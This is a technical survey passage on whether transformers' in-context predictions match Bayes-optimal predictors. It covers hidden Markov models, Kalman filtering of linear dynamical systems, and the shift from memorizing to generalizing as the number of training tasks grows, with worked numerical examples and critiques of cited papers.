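For example, suppose someone tosses the 0.8 coin or the 0.2 coin, and secretly swaps them with probability 0.1 before each new toss. The first toss is a one, so the probability that it was the 0.8 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Because of the possible swap, the probability that the next toss uses the 0.8 coin is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and that toss gives a one with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. Without swaps, this probability would be 0.68.

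The order of the tosses now matters because recent tosses are better evidence about the current coin. The probability that the next toss is 1 is 0.53 after 1, 1, 0 and 0.62 after 1, 0, 1. Without swaps, it would be 0.68 after either prompt.

Experiments with HMMs differ in how the network gets the parameters. In some, the parameters are the same in every training sequence, so the network can store them in its weights. In others, they change from sequence to sequence, and the network either reads them in the prompt or has to infer them from the symbols alone.

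### One HMM for all of training

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on sequences from a single HMM with three states and three symbols. The smallest network that reliably solved the task had one layer, one attention head and a width of 64. Its attention concentrated on a few recent symbols instead of the whole sequence.

The network's predictions closely matched those of a finite-window predictor, which scores each possible next symbol by adding up one weight for each of the last eight symbols, then converts the scores into probabilities. Dai and colleagues calculated the weights that minimize the log loss and compared them with those implied by the network's output layer. The differences were small and shrank as the window grew to about six symbols.

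A short window is enough because the effect of old symbols on an HMM's predictions fades. In the coin example, each possible swap moves the probability of the 0.8 coin a fifth of the way back toward one half, so a toss from long ago has almost no effect on the prediction. The window rule is an approximation even for the last eight symbols. With three symbols, there are 6,561 possible windows, and the exact prediction can depend on the whole combination, while the rule uses only 24 pairs of position and symbol. Because this approximation can be close to optimal, near-optimal predictions on a fixed HMM are not evidence that a network runs the forward algorithm.

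### Parameters in the prompt

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used a new HMM for every sequence and encoded its transition and emission matrices in a header at the start of the prompt. Each HMM had five states and five symbols, and all matrix rows had the uniform prior. The transformer had nine layers and 2.68 million parameters, and trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences with 20 observations each.

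The main measure was the average absolute difference between the entropy of the transformer's prediction and that of the exact Bayesian prediction. Entropy measures only how spread out a distribution is, so this is a weaker test than comparing the predictions directly. The error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 observations, 0.0125 bits at 30 and 0.0288 bits at 50. A feed-forward network of the same size had errors of about 0.4 bits at both 20 and 50.

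Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of the error beyond 20 observations as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive update that works at any position. The finite-window result suggests another explanation, because a predictor that uses only recent symbols would also continue past the training length without a sudden jump in error. Removing attention from the top two layers raised the error to 0.0016 bits at 20 observations and 1.79 bits at 50. Prediction on longer sequences therefore depends on these layers, but this result does not show whether the layers carry out a recursion or use only a window of recent symbols.

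The smallest error also needs confirmation, because another transformer in the same paper's comparison of architectures, with about 2.7 million parameters, had an error of 0.049 bits, roughly 650 times larger. Agarwal and colleagues say that the more accurate network was optimized for the task. Mamba, which carries a memory state forward instead of using attention, had an error of 0.024 bits in the comparison, lower than the transformer's. The paper also defines the exact entropy over the next symbol in one place and over the hidden states in another.

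A direct comparison of the distributions raises a similar problem. The reported KL divergence is 0.00011 nats and the total variation distance is 0.018. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.0074 for a KL divergence of that size, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two come from different predictions. The network was probably close to the exact answer at the training length, but we can't tell from the published numbers how close.

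### Parameters that the network must infer

If the parameters are unknown and not in the prompt, the Bayes-optimal predictor averages over all possible HMMs and all hidden states. For a given path of hidden states, the counts-plus-one rule applies to both the transitions and the emissions, so the exact prediction is a weighted sum over all paths. With three states and 20 observations, there are about 3.5 billion paths. An inference problem of this kind arises for the language model in the theory of Xie and colleagues.

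Dai and colleagues tested 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models (HMMs), without further training. The HMMs had four hidden states and an alphabet of two, four or eight symbols, and the prompts contained up to 4,096 symbols. As the prompt grew, the language models' predictions in most cases approached those of the forward algorithm with the true parameters. No single method for learning HMMs matched the language models' predictions in every setting.

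The forward algorithm with the true parameters is the best reference only once the prompt is long enough to infer those parameters. On shorter prompts, even an optimal predictor would do worse. As prompts get longer, any method that eventually learns the HMM will approach this reference. The language models' training prior is also unknown, so these experiments cannot measure the gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Training a small transformer on HMMs drawn at random from a known prior would make it possible to measure this gap on short prompts. With three states and ten observations, the exact prediction requires a sum over only 59,049 hidden-state paths.

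## Do transformers match the Kalman filter?

A linear dynamical system is the continuous counterpart of a hidden Markov model. Its hidden state is a vector $x_t$, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, which changes at each step by a linear rule plus noise. The predictor sees only the outputs $y_t$, which are noisy linear functions of the state:

$$x_t=Fx_{t-1}+q_t,\qquad y_t=Hx_t+r_t.$$

The noise terms $q_t$ and $r_t$ are Gaussian with mean zero and covariances $Q$ and $R$. Each task is one system, defined by its $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$.

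### The Kalman filter

If the system is known, the posterior over the current state is Gaussian, so a mean $\hat x_t$ and a covariance $P_t$ describe it completely. The Kalman filter updates both with each output, much as the forward algorithm updates the state probabilities of a hidden Markov model. Before seeing $y_t$, it predicts

$$\hat x_t^-=F\hat x_{t-1},\qquad P_t^-=FP_{t-1}F^\top+Q.$$

It then calculates the gain, which sets how far the new output moves the estimate:

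$$K_t=P_t^-H^\top(HP_t^-H^\top+R)^{-1}.$$

Finally, it corrects the prediction:

$$\hat x_t=\hat x_t^-+K_t(y_t-H\hat x_t^-),\qquad P_t=(I-K_tH)P_t^-.$$

The posterior predictive for $y_t$ is Gaussian with mean $H\hat x_t^-$ and covariance $HP_t^-H^\top+R$.

Suppose the state is a single number, $F$ is 0.9, $H$ is 1 and both noise variances are 1. The prediction variance soon settles at the value that solves $P=0.81\,P/(P+1)+1$, which is about 1.48. The gain is then 1.48/2.48, or about 0.60. Each step multiplies the old estimate by 0.9 × (1 − 0.60), so an output's weight shrinks to 0.36 of its value with every step back. The prediction for the next output is

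$$0.538\,y_t+0.195\,y_{t-1}+0.071\,y_{t-2}+\dots$$

Using only the last three outputs raises the expected squared error from 2.484 to 2.492, about 0.3 percent. An attention layer can compute a weighted sum over a few recent tokens, so a transformer can come close to the Kalman filter without carrying a state estimate forward.

A short window of past outputs is not enough for some systems. If $F$ is 0.99 and the process noise variance is 0.01, the weight on an output shrinks by a factor of 0.90 per step, so it takes about 23 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

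### Knowing the system and having to learn it

The Kalman filter is Bayes-optimal for a learner who knows the system. In many experiments, however, the program draws a new system for each sequence and gives the transformer only the outputs. A filter that receives the true system is then an oracle, and the Bayes-optimal learner has to average over all the systems that could have produced the prompt:

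$$\hat y_{t+1}=\int \mathbb{E}[y_{t+1}\mid D,\theta]\;p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the system and $D$ for the outputs so far. For each $\theta$, the Kalman filter gives both the prediction and the likelihood of the prompt, but the integral over $\theta$ usually has no closed form.

For example, let $F$ be 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability, keep the other settings and start the state from its long-run distribution. After a first output of 2, the oracle predicts 1.51 if $F$ is 0.9 and −1.51 if $F$ is −0.9. One output gives no information about the sign, so the Bayes-optimal learner predicts 0. Its expected squared error is 4.97, compared with 2.68 for the oracle. If the second output is 1.5, the odds become 5.4 to 1 in favor of 0.9, and the learner's next prediction is 1.09, between the two filters' predictions of 1.35 and −0.34.

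On average over the prior, the three expected losses therefore have a fixed order:

$$L_{\text{oracle}}\le L_{\text{Bayes}}\le L_{\text{model}}.$$

A network that matches the oracle's loss must also match the Bayes-optimal learner's, because the Bayes-optimal loss can't be lower than the oracle's or higher than the network's. If the network does worse than the oracle, the difference combines the network's own errors with the unavoidable error from not knowing the system.

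### What a transformer can represent

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, proved that one attention layer can approximate the filter for a single known system. The layer receives the last few outputs and its own earlier state estimates. For each pair of output and estimate, it computes the new estimate that one Kalman update would give, then averages these results, giving more weight to those closest to the newest one. A temperature parameter controls how sharply the weights concentrate, and raising it enough keeps the layer's estimates within any chosen distance of the filter's at all times.

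With a window of one pair, the layer is exactly the Kalman filter, so attention mainly has to preserve the existing recursion. A transformer that predicts outputs doesn't normally receive its own state estimates as input. Goel and Bartlett did not train any models and left what transformers learn in training to future work.

Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, constructed a transformer that approximates the Kalman filter for systems described in the prompt. They broke the filter's recursions into matrix products, transposes, sums and divisions, each of which a transformer can approximate. When outputs are scalar, the matrix inverse in the gain becomes an ordinary division. The construction repeats these operations for every output, and each repetition needs the previous result. The 32-layer network they trained couldn't run this construction as written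 on a prompt with 40 outputs, so it must have learned a different procedure.

### Results when the prompt describes the system

Akram and Vikalo's main experiments used eight-dimensional states, scalar outputs and a network of width 512 with four attention heads. Training used batches of 64 and prompts that grew from 10 to 40 outputs. The transition matrix $F$ and the noise covariances were drawn at random for each sequence, and the measurement vector, the equivalent of $H$, was redrawn at every time step. The noise variances rose gradually over 100,000 training steps to a maximum of 0.025.

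$F$ was drawn in one of two ways. The first mixed the identity matrix with a random orthogonal matrix, which gave systems where the influence of past states fades slowly or not at all. The second used symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the state usually fades.

When the prompt contained all the parameters, the Kalman filter was the Bayes-optimal reference. The other baselines were least squares, ridge regression and stochastic gradient descent, which treat the hidden state as a constant. Akram and Vikalo measured the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each method. For the slowly forgetting systems, the network was closest to the Kalman filter. For the fading systems, it was closest to stochastic gradient descent on short prompts and moved toward the Kalman filter as the prompt grew. Beyond about 30 outputs, the difference from the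 filter continued to shrink slowly.

Removing the noise covariances from the prompt barely changed the results. Akram and Vikalo suggest that the network may infer them, but a fixed guess could work almost as well. In the scalar example, assuming twice the true process noise raises the filter's expected squared error by only 1.3 percent. A Kalman filter that uses the prior's average noise levels would be a better control than one given the true levels.

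Removing $F$ as well made a large difference. With eight state dimensions, the network's predictions most resembled those of gradient descent. With two, the same architecture approached the fully informed Kalman filter as the prompt grew. The eight-dimensional result doesn't establish that the network failed, because the Bayes-optimal learner may also be far from the fully informed filter on such prompts. An eight-dimensional $F$ has 29 or 36 free parameters, depending on how the program draws it, and the network had at most 40 scalar outputs from which to infer them.

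In another test, the prompt contained only the past outputs, without the measurement vectors, and the error rose sharply. Even the Bayes-optimal predictor's error would have risen, because the program draws each measurement vector independently from a Gaussian with mean zero, which makes the expected next output zero whatever the past outputs were.

### Nonlinear systems and the size of the network

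The posterior is no longer Gaussian if the state changes nonlinearly. The extended Kalman filter approximates the dynamics by a straight line around the current estimate. A particle filter instead follows many simulated states, called particles, and weights them by how well they explain the outputs. Its approximation approaches the exact posterior as the number of particles grows.

Akram and Vikalo trained networks on a two-dimensional system with the update $F\tanh(2x)$ plus noise. With 16 layers, the network's accuracy was similar to that of both filters. They then varied the depth at a width of 512 and measured the mean squared difference from each method on prompts with 40 outputs:

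| Layers | Particle filter | Extended Kalman filter | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1.028 | 0.746 |
| 2 | 0.227 | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.319 |

Networks with one or two layers were closer to regression methods that ignore the dynamics, and deeper networks were closer to the filters. Wider networks were also closer to the filters. With eight layers, the difference from the particle filter fell from 1.04 at width 8 to 0.034 at width 512. Doubling the depth to 16 layers brought no further improvement, and part of the remaining difference could be the particle filter's own sampling error.

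In a harder task, the network tracked a moving target from noisy distances and angles without knowing its turn rate. It had a lower error than the extended Kalman filter and the particle filter, so the particle filter was not a close approximation to the exact posterior mean here. Extended Kalman filters are a weak reference for similar reasons. *In-context learning of state estimators* (2023) compared a transformer with two extended Kalman filters on a system with one unknown parameter, and linked part of the filters' behavior to their linear approximation and the choice of initial state.

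### Results when the network has to infer the system

The best-known result for unknown linear systems comes from Balim, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*. They used systems with ten state dimensions, five outputs per step and noise variances of 0.01. They drew the entries of $F$ and $H$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescaled $F$ so that its largest eigenvalue was 0.95. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 256 on 20,000 systems with 50 time steps each, for 10,000 training steps with batches of 64, without giving it the system parameters.

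On 1,000 new systems, the transformer matched a Kalman filter given each system's parameters after about 20 steps. By the ordering above, it must by then also have been close to the Bayes-optimal learner. Its larger error before step 20 is little evidence that it was suboptimal, because even the best learner needs data to identify the system.

This prior makes the task easier than 150 unknown matrix entries and only twenty steps would suggest. A random matrix with positive entries has one large eigenvalue, and here the others are typically no larger than about 0.2 after rescaling. Almost all of the memory therefore lies in one direction, which is similar in every system.

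Balim and colleagues also tested a harder prior, using triangular matrices with diagonal entries between −0.95 and 0.95. These systems can have several directions that fade slowly, so outputs from long ago matter more. The transformer matched the Kalman filter less closely on them. Balim and colleagues expect longer prompts to help, but part of the gap may again be the unavoidable error from having to learn the system.

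In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) compared a small transformer with a selective state-space model, the attention-free family that includes Mamba. The systems had five state dimensions, three outputs, and matrix entries between −1 and 1. The researchers trained both networks for 50 epochs on 10,000 systems with 50 time steps each. Both networks' errors leveled off after a short period, and the informed Kalman filter had the lowest error.

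Tang and colleagues stress that the state-space model has 662,000 parameters and the transformer 3.3 million. However, the transformer they describe, with two layers of width 64, needs only about 100,000. They used the GPT-2 architecture, and most of the remaining parameters are probably in its word-embedding table, which this task doesn't use. The transformer was probably the smaller network in practice, so the comparison doesn't show that state-space models need fewer parameters.

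### Comparisons with the Bayes-optimal learner

Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, used the right reference for unknown systems. They approximated the integral over systems by sampling randomly from the known prior, then measured each network's excess loss relative to that approximation. The systems had four state dimensions and two outputs, and the networks trained on 100,000 systems with prompts of 32 outputs. The excess loss of a one-layer selective state-space model fell to near zero. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the random sampling found the few systems that fit a given prompt.

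The transformer in this comparison stayed well above the Bayes-optimal loss, but it was a single layer of linear attention, which Zhang and Xing treat as a method that ignores the order of the outputs. In their formula, it predicts a slightly shrunken average of the past outputs. In the scalar example, such an average has an expected squared error of about 6.3 on long prompts, compared with 2.5 for the Kalman filter. Their theorem that state-space models beat this kind of method is little evidence about deeper transformers, and Balim and colleagues found that deeper transformers could match the oracle.

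Zhang and Xing also prove that the trained state-space model converges to the Bayes-optimal predictor, but they assume a sufficiently expressive network and a global optimum of training. Under those assumptions, the result follows directly from minimizing the squared loss. Their separate proof that the architecture can represent the Kalman filter contains an algebraic slip. It multiplies the old estimate by $F-KH$ instead of $F-KHF$, which gives 0.30 instead of 0.36 in the scalar example. The conclusion still holds, because the network could use the correct matrix just as easily.

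*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) shows that when training minimizes a two-layer linear model's prediction error on one long sequence from one system, the model's hidden layer approximates the Kalman filter's state estimates, up to a change of coordinates. The extension to many systems, where the model would have to learn each one in context, remains open.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) uses a simpler reference for early predictions, a pseudoinverse predictor based on the smallest transition matrix that fits the steps seen so far. On held-out linear systems, a transformer's errors at early positions approached those of this predictor as training went on. The pseudoinverse predictor would be Bayes-optimal if the states were noise-free and the matrix entries were independent Gaussians, for the same reason that least squares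 is in noise-free regression.

### Changes in noise, dynamics and length

In several reported experiments, a transformer beat the Kalman filter, usually because the filter had the wrong model. Balim and colleagues made each noise term the sum of five successive random draws, so neighboring noise terms were correlated. The transformer, trained on correlated noise, had a lower error than the Kalman filter, which assumed independent noise. Tang and colleagues found the same with noise averaged over 15 steps. A filter whose state included the recent random draws would be Bayes-optimal, so neither transformer could beat it on average.

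Both groups also replaced the system halfway through a sequence. The transformers' errors jumped and then fell as outputs from the new system arrived. Balim and colleagues found that errors fell more slowly than at the start of the sequence, because the prompt still contained data from the old system. The networks that Tang and colleagues tested had been trained only on sequences without a switch. A Bayes-optimal learner whose prior excludes switches would also treat all the outputs as evidence about a single system, so a slow recovery is not necessarily a departure from optimal prediction under that prior.

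Balim and colleagues trained a transformer with noise variances of 0.1 and found that it performed worse at other noise levels, especially higher ones. This failure is harder to excuse because, when both variances rise by the same factor, the Kalman gain stays the same and the informed filter's predictions scale with the outputs. The network had apparently not learned this scaling.

Tang and colleagues trained a transformer and a state-space model on sequences of 30 steps and tested them on sequences of 50. The transformer's error rose clearly after step 30, while the state-space model's stayed fairly stable. The Kalman recursion is the same at every step, so a network that had learned it independently of position would not have shown this rise. The most likely cause is that GPT-2 normally learns a separate embedding for each position, and those for steps 31 to 50 would have received no training.

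## Which prior does a model follow when it trains on finitely many tasks?

Some of the networks above, including those of Balim and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, trained on a fixed pool of tasks. They still came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor for the full task distribution on new tasks.

A finite set of $M$ training tasks is itself a prior, with probability $1/M$ on each task and zero on all others. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this prior, called the memorizing predictor, has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. It is therefore puzzling that a network can end up following the generalizing predictor, which is Bayes-optimal for the distribution that produced the set but has a higher loss on the training tasks.

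### The memorizing predictor

For linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and training tasks $w_1,\dots,w_M$, the memorizing predictor's weight vector after $n$ examples is

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^M p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^n (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

Papers on linear regression call it discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE). The $p_i$ are the tasks' posterior probabilities, calculated the same way as for Pathak and colleagues' mixtures. If the full distribution is Gaussian, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression.

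Suppose each task is a single weight, the training tasks are 1 and −0.5, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt holds one example with input 1 and output 0.6. The weight 1 gives an error of 0.4, so its likelihood is proportional to exp(−0.32) = 0.73. The weight −0.5 gives an error of 1.1, so its likelihood is proportional to exp(−2.42) = 0.09. The posterior probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11, so the memorizing estimate is 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 0.5, or about 0.84. Ridge regression for a standard Gaussian prior gives 0.6/1.25 = 0.48.

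The memorizing estimate is more accurate on the training tasks. After one example with input 1, its expected squared error is about 0.11, compared with 0.185 for ridge. But if the true weight is 0.6, which is not in the list, ridge approaches 0.6 as examples are added, while the memorizing estimate approaches 1, the nearest weight in the list. With ten examples at input 1 and an average output of 0.6, the ridge estimate is 0.585 and the memorizing estimate is 1 to many decimal places.

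A longer list of training tasks shrinks this error, but only slowly when there are many dimensions. By a rough calculation for eight dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random training tasks is about 0.9 away from a typical new task. With noise variance 0.25, ridge regression recovers the weights to within about 0.55 after 15 examples. The list would need well over a million tasks for the nearest one to usually be within that distance.

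### When do transformers stop memorizing?

Most later work on this question starts from an experiment by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew $M$ weight vectors, one per task, from a standard Gaussian in eight dimensions and kept this list fixed throughout training. Each training sequence used a random task from the list with new inputs and new noise, so the network could memorize tasks but not sequences. Sequences held 16 examples with noise variance 0.25. The main network had 8 layers, a width of 128 and two attention heads, and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256. That is 128 million sequences, or about two million per task when $M = 64$ and 3,900 when $M = 32{,}768$.

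With up to about 64 tasks, the network's loss on the training tasks closely tracked the memorizing predictor's, and its loss on new tasks was much higher than ridge's. With more tasks, the network approached ridge on both kinds of task. Its loss on new tasks fell far below the memorizing predictor's, while its loss on the training tasks rose above the minimum.

The next test used new tasks on the path between two training tasks, rescaled to the average length of the two. A memorizing predictor does worst at the middle of the path. With $2^5$ training tasks, the network did as badly there as the memorizing predictor. With $2^{10}$ it did better than the memorizing predictor but worse than ridge, and with $2^{15}$ it matched ridge.

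Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had simply stored a blurred copy of the list of training tasks. They replaced each training task in the prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud's width to give the best possible performance on new tasks. In the one-dimensional example, clouds with variance 0.25 change the estimate from 0.84 to 0.61. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the transformer predicted new tasks better than the predictor based on this blurred prior, so imprecise storage alone does not explain its accuracy.

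### The task-diversity threshold

Adding training data without adding tasks should move a network toward the memorizing predictor, since that predictor minimizes the training loss. Raventós and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024 and kept the number of steps fixed. With $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks, the extra data did move the network's predictions away from ridge. The effect reversed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and above this threshold, more sequences per task brought the network closer to ridge on both training tasks and new tasks. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. For a given number of tasks, runs with the same total number of sequences gave the same results, whether the batches held 128, 256 or 512 sequences.

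The network stops matching the memorizing predictor at about $2^6$ tasks after one particular amount of training, so this number should rise if training continues. The threshold of $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ tasks is where the effect of additional training reverses, from moving the network toward the memorizing predictor to moving it away. A network trained on $2^{12}$ tasks may therefore look like ridge regression when training stops, but more data would move it toward the memorizing predictor.

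In 2023, Panwar and colleagues repeated the regression experiment with lists of 2 to $2^{20}$ tasks, and compared each final network with the memorizing predictor and ridge on prompts of 15 examples. The networks agreed with the memorizing predictor up to $2^6$ tasks, fell between the two from $2^7$ to $2^{11}$, and agreed with ridge from $2^{12}$. Comparing them at a single point in training thus makes the shift appear complete at fewer tasks than the reversal test does.

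Raventós and colleagues extrapolate that the change from one predictor to the other will become a sudden jump at the threshold as the number of sequences per task grows without limit. Their best evidence is that a smaller network's threshold stayed the same when it trained on eight times as much data. However, the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss at every finite $M$, so a finite experiment can't rule out that a network would move toward it much later.

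*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), also reports two thresholds, for a two-layer transformer of width 64 trained on finite lists of ten-state Markov chains. Below about 94 chains, the network never learned the generalizing predictor, which uses transition frequencies. Between 94 and about 7,000, it learned that predictor but switched to the memorizing one after enough training. Above 7,000, it should keep the generalizing predictor however long it trains. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to competition between circuits during training and the upper one to the network's limited capacity to encode the chains. The upper threshold is the closer counterpart of $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ in regression, and it too is extrapolated, from how long networks trained on fewer chains took to start memorizing.

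*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the shift as very robust across settings, including linear regression and a task in which the network predicts draws from an urn of colored balls.

### Weight decay, network size and dimension

Raventós and colleagues then measured how the threshold depends on the network and the task.

| Network | Dimensions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
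| 4 layers, width 64 | 8 | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ |
| 8 layers, width 128 | 8 | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 8 | about $2^{14}$ |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 16 | about $2^{15}$ |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 32 | about $2^{16}$ |

Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but changing the width of the 8-layer network had no effect, which suggests that capacity stops mattering once a network is large enough. A storage limit alone doesn't explain these thresholds. It would fit the difference between the two networks, since the 8-layer network has roughly eight times as many parameters and an eight times higher threshold. But it would also lower the threshold in higher dimensions, where each task consists of more numbers, and the threshold rose instead.

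The tests with 16 and 32 dimensions used prompts twice as long as the dimension and raised the noise variance in proportion to the dimension, to 0.5 and 1, to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold doubled each time the dimension doubled. With $2^{20}$ training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge at every dimension, while the memorizing predictor moved further from ridge as the dimension grew.

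Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters during training. Strengthening it over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold, but it also made networks trained on many tasks match ridge regression less closely. A lower threshold therefore doesn't mean that a network generalizes better.

The threshold was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks when every weight came from a Laplace distribution, so it does not depend on a Gaussian prior. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and exact predictions are harder to compute for it, so the reference was a network trained with a new task for every sequence.

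Networks trained on long lists of tasks also have parameters similar to those of networks trained on unlimited tasks. Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on a finite list and one on unlimited tasks, and measured how much this raised the training loss. The rise was small for lists of at least about $2^{13}$ tasks and large for shorter ones.

In all these experiments, a longer list of tasks also means fewer training sequences per task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tries to separate the two effects using a group of minor tasks that makes up 10 percent of the training data. As the number of minor tasks grew, the networks switched from one way of inferring the task to another, which the paper compares to the transition in regression. Runs with different amounts of data per task indicated that the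 switch came from having less data per task, not from having more tasks. Wider networks switched at a larger number of minor tasks, about 390 at width 512 compared with about 32 at width 32. The effect of data per task fits the regression results below the threshold, where more data favors memorizing, but not those above it, where it favors ridge.

### Families of monomials

The experiments so far used a finite list of individual tasks, but Panwar and colleagues also tested a finite list of task families, each containing infinitely many tasks. Their inputs had ten dimensions, which gives 55 monomials of degree two (45 products of two different coordinates and 10 squares). Each family is a set of 10 of these monomials, and each task in it is a weighted sum of them with standard Gaussian weights and no noise. Before training, they fixed $K$ random families, with $K$ between 10 and 5,000. The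 prompts held up to 124 examples.

There are about $2.9\times10^{10}$ possible families, so even the longest list contained fewer than one in five million of them. The paper gives the number of possible families as $3^{10}$, which is only 59,049 and must be a misprint for $3\times10^{10}$.

With few training families, the networks predicted functions from those families well and functions from other families badly. As the number of training families $K$ grew, their errors on new families fell to match least squares on all 55 monomials, and then Lasso. These errors also approached those of a network trained on the full distribution of families, which served as a proxy for the generalizing predictor because the exact one takes a lot of computation. Errors on training families rose at the same time, and with enough families the two errors became almost identical.

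For the finite list, the Bayes-optimal predictor is the mixture rule applied to $K$ families. Any family can fit ten noise-free examples exactly, but the eleventh rules out every wrong one. On a training family, this memorizing predictor therefore has no error from the eleventh example on. On a new family, the eleventh example rules out all $K$ families and leaves the posterior undefined. Evidence that a network departs from this predictor therefore comes from the training families, where a network that needs as many examples as Lasso has a higher loss than necessary. Panwar and colleagues did not include the memorizing predictor among their baselines, although averaging over even 5,000 families would have taken little compute, so the size of this excess loss is unknown.

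### A theory based on linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the effect of task diversity for a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the softmax. Its inputs have variance $1/d$ in each of $d$ dimensions, and its tasks come from a list of $k$ standard Gaussian vectors. Apart from a term that uses the squared outputs, the model's prediction for a query $x$ after $\ell$ examples is

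$$\hat y=x^\top\,\Gamma\,\Big(\frac{d}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}y_i\,x_i\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is a noisy estimate of the task's true weight vector and equals it on average. Training adjusts only the matrix $\Gamma$.

The number of training tasks $k$ has to grow with the dimension $d$. If we expand the squared loss and ignore the squared-output term, the tasks enter only through the matrix $\frac1k\sum_j w_jw_j^\top$, which is close to the identity when there are many tasks. When $k<d$, no task covers the remaining $d-k$ directions, so training does not push the model to predict correctly along them. On average, a fraction $1-k/d$ of a new task's squared length lies in those directions.

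Lu and colleagues let the dimension, the prompt length and the number of tasks grow in proportion to one another, and the number of training sequences grow with $d^2$. They then measured the model's error on new tasks minus its error on training tasks. Let $\kappa=k/d$, let $\rho$ be the noise variance, and let $c$ be the ratio of $n/d^2$ to $\ell/d$, where $n$ is the number of training sequences. When $n/d^2$ and $\ell/d$ both become very large, the difference is

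$$(1-\kappa)\Big(1+\frac{\rho\,c}{1+\rho}\Big)\ \text{ for }\kappa<1,\qquad 0\ \text{ for }\kappa>1.$$

With half as many tasks as dimensions and little noise, the difference is about 0.5, half the variance of the noise-free output. The transition is at one task per dimension. For moderate prompt lengths and amounts of data, the difference instead shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$. The memorizing predictor's difference shrinks far more slowly, because a list of tasks has to be exponentially long in $d$ to fill the space of tasks.

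Lu and colleagues trained transformers with two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The difference, plotted against $\kappa$, followed roughly the same curve in all three dimensions and approached zero slightly below one task per dimension. This supports the prediction that the required number of tasks grows linearly with the dimension, as do the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured.

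The two results differ on how many tasks are needed. The measured thresholds correspond to about 2,000 tasks per dimension, and at one task per dimension the transformers of Raventós and colleagues were still memorizing. Part of the reason is that a network can have equal errors on training tasks and new tasks without following ridge. The training budgets also differ greatly, since Lu and colleagues used fixed sets of $10d^2$ sequences, at most 64,000. The most important difference is probably the model. As Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, linear attention cannot express the memorizing predictor, so the theory cannot describe whether a network memorizes or generalizes.

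*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) develops a related theory for functions that apply a fixed nonlinearity to one weighted sum of the inputs. In its simulations with 24 dimensions and 1.2 million sequences, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the gap in error between training tasks and new ones. A learner with fixed features became less accurate on the training tasks as a result, while a learner that could adapt its features mainly improved on new tasks.

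### Does the number of tasks matter, or their distribution?

The linear-attention calculation suggests that a short list of tasks could work as well as a long one if it had the right covariance. In three dimensions, the four tasks (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) have mean zero, and their covariance is exactly the identity. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on four tasks with these properties. It learned to predict new tasks almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorizing after a billion training sequences, though they expect that it eventually would.

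They then ran a similar test on 12-layer transformers in the setting of Raventós and colleagues, with eight dimensions, prompts of 16 examples and noise variance 0.25. Every network trained on 256 tasks with mean zero and identity covariance, so the task lists differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, which measures how far the fourth moments are from those of a Gaussian. With a random Gaussian list, the transformer first approached ridge and then began to memorize. A list with 30 percent of the usual fourth cumulant delayed memorization, and with a fourth cumulant of zero the network stayed close to ridge throughout training.

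Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. Their experiment shows that 256 tasks can be enough for a transformer to generalize when it would otherwise start to memorize. But the number still matters when the tasks are drawn at random, because longer lists of tasks have moments closer to those of a Gaussian.

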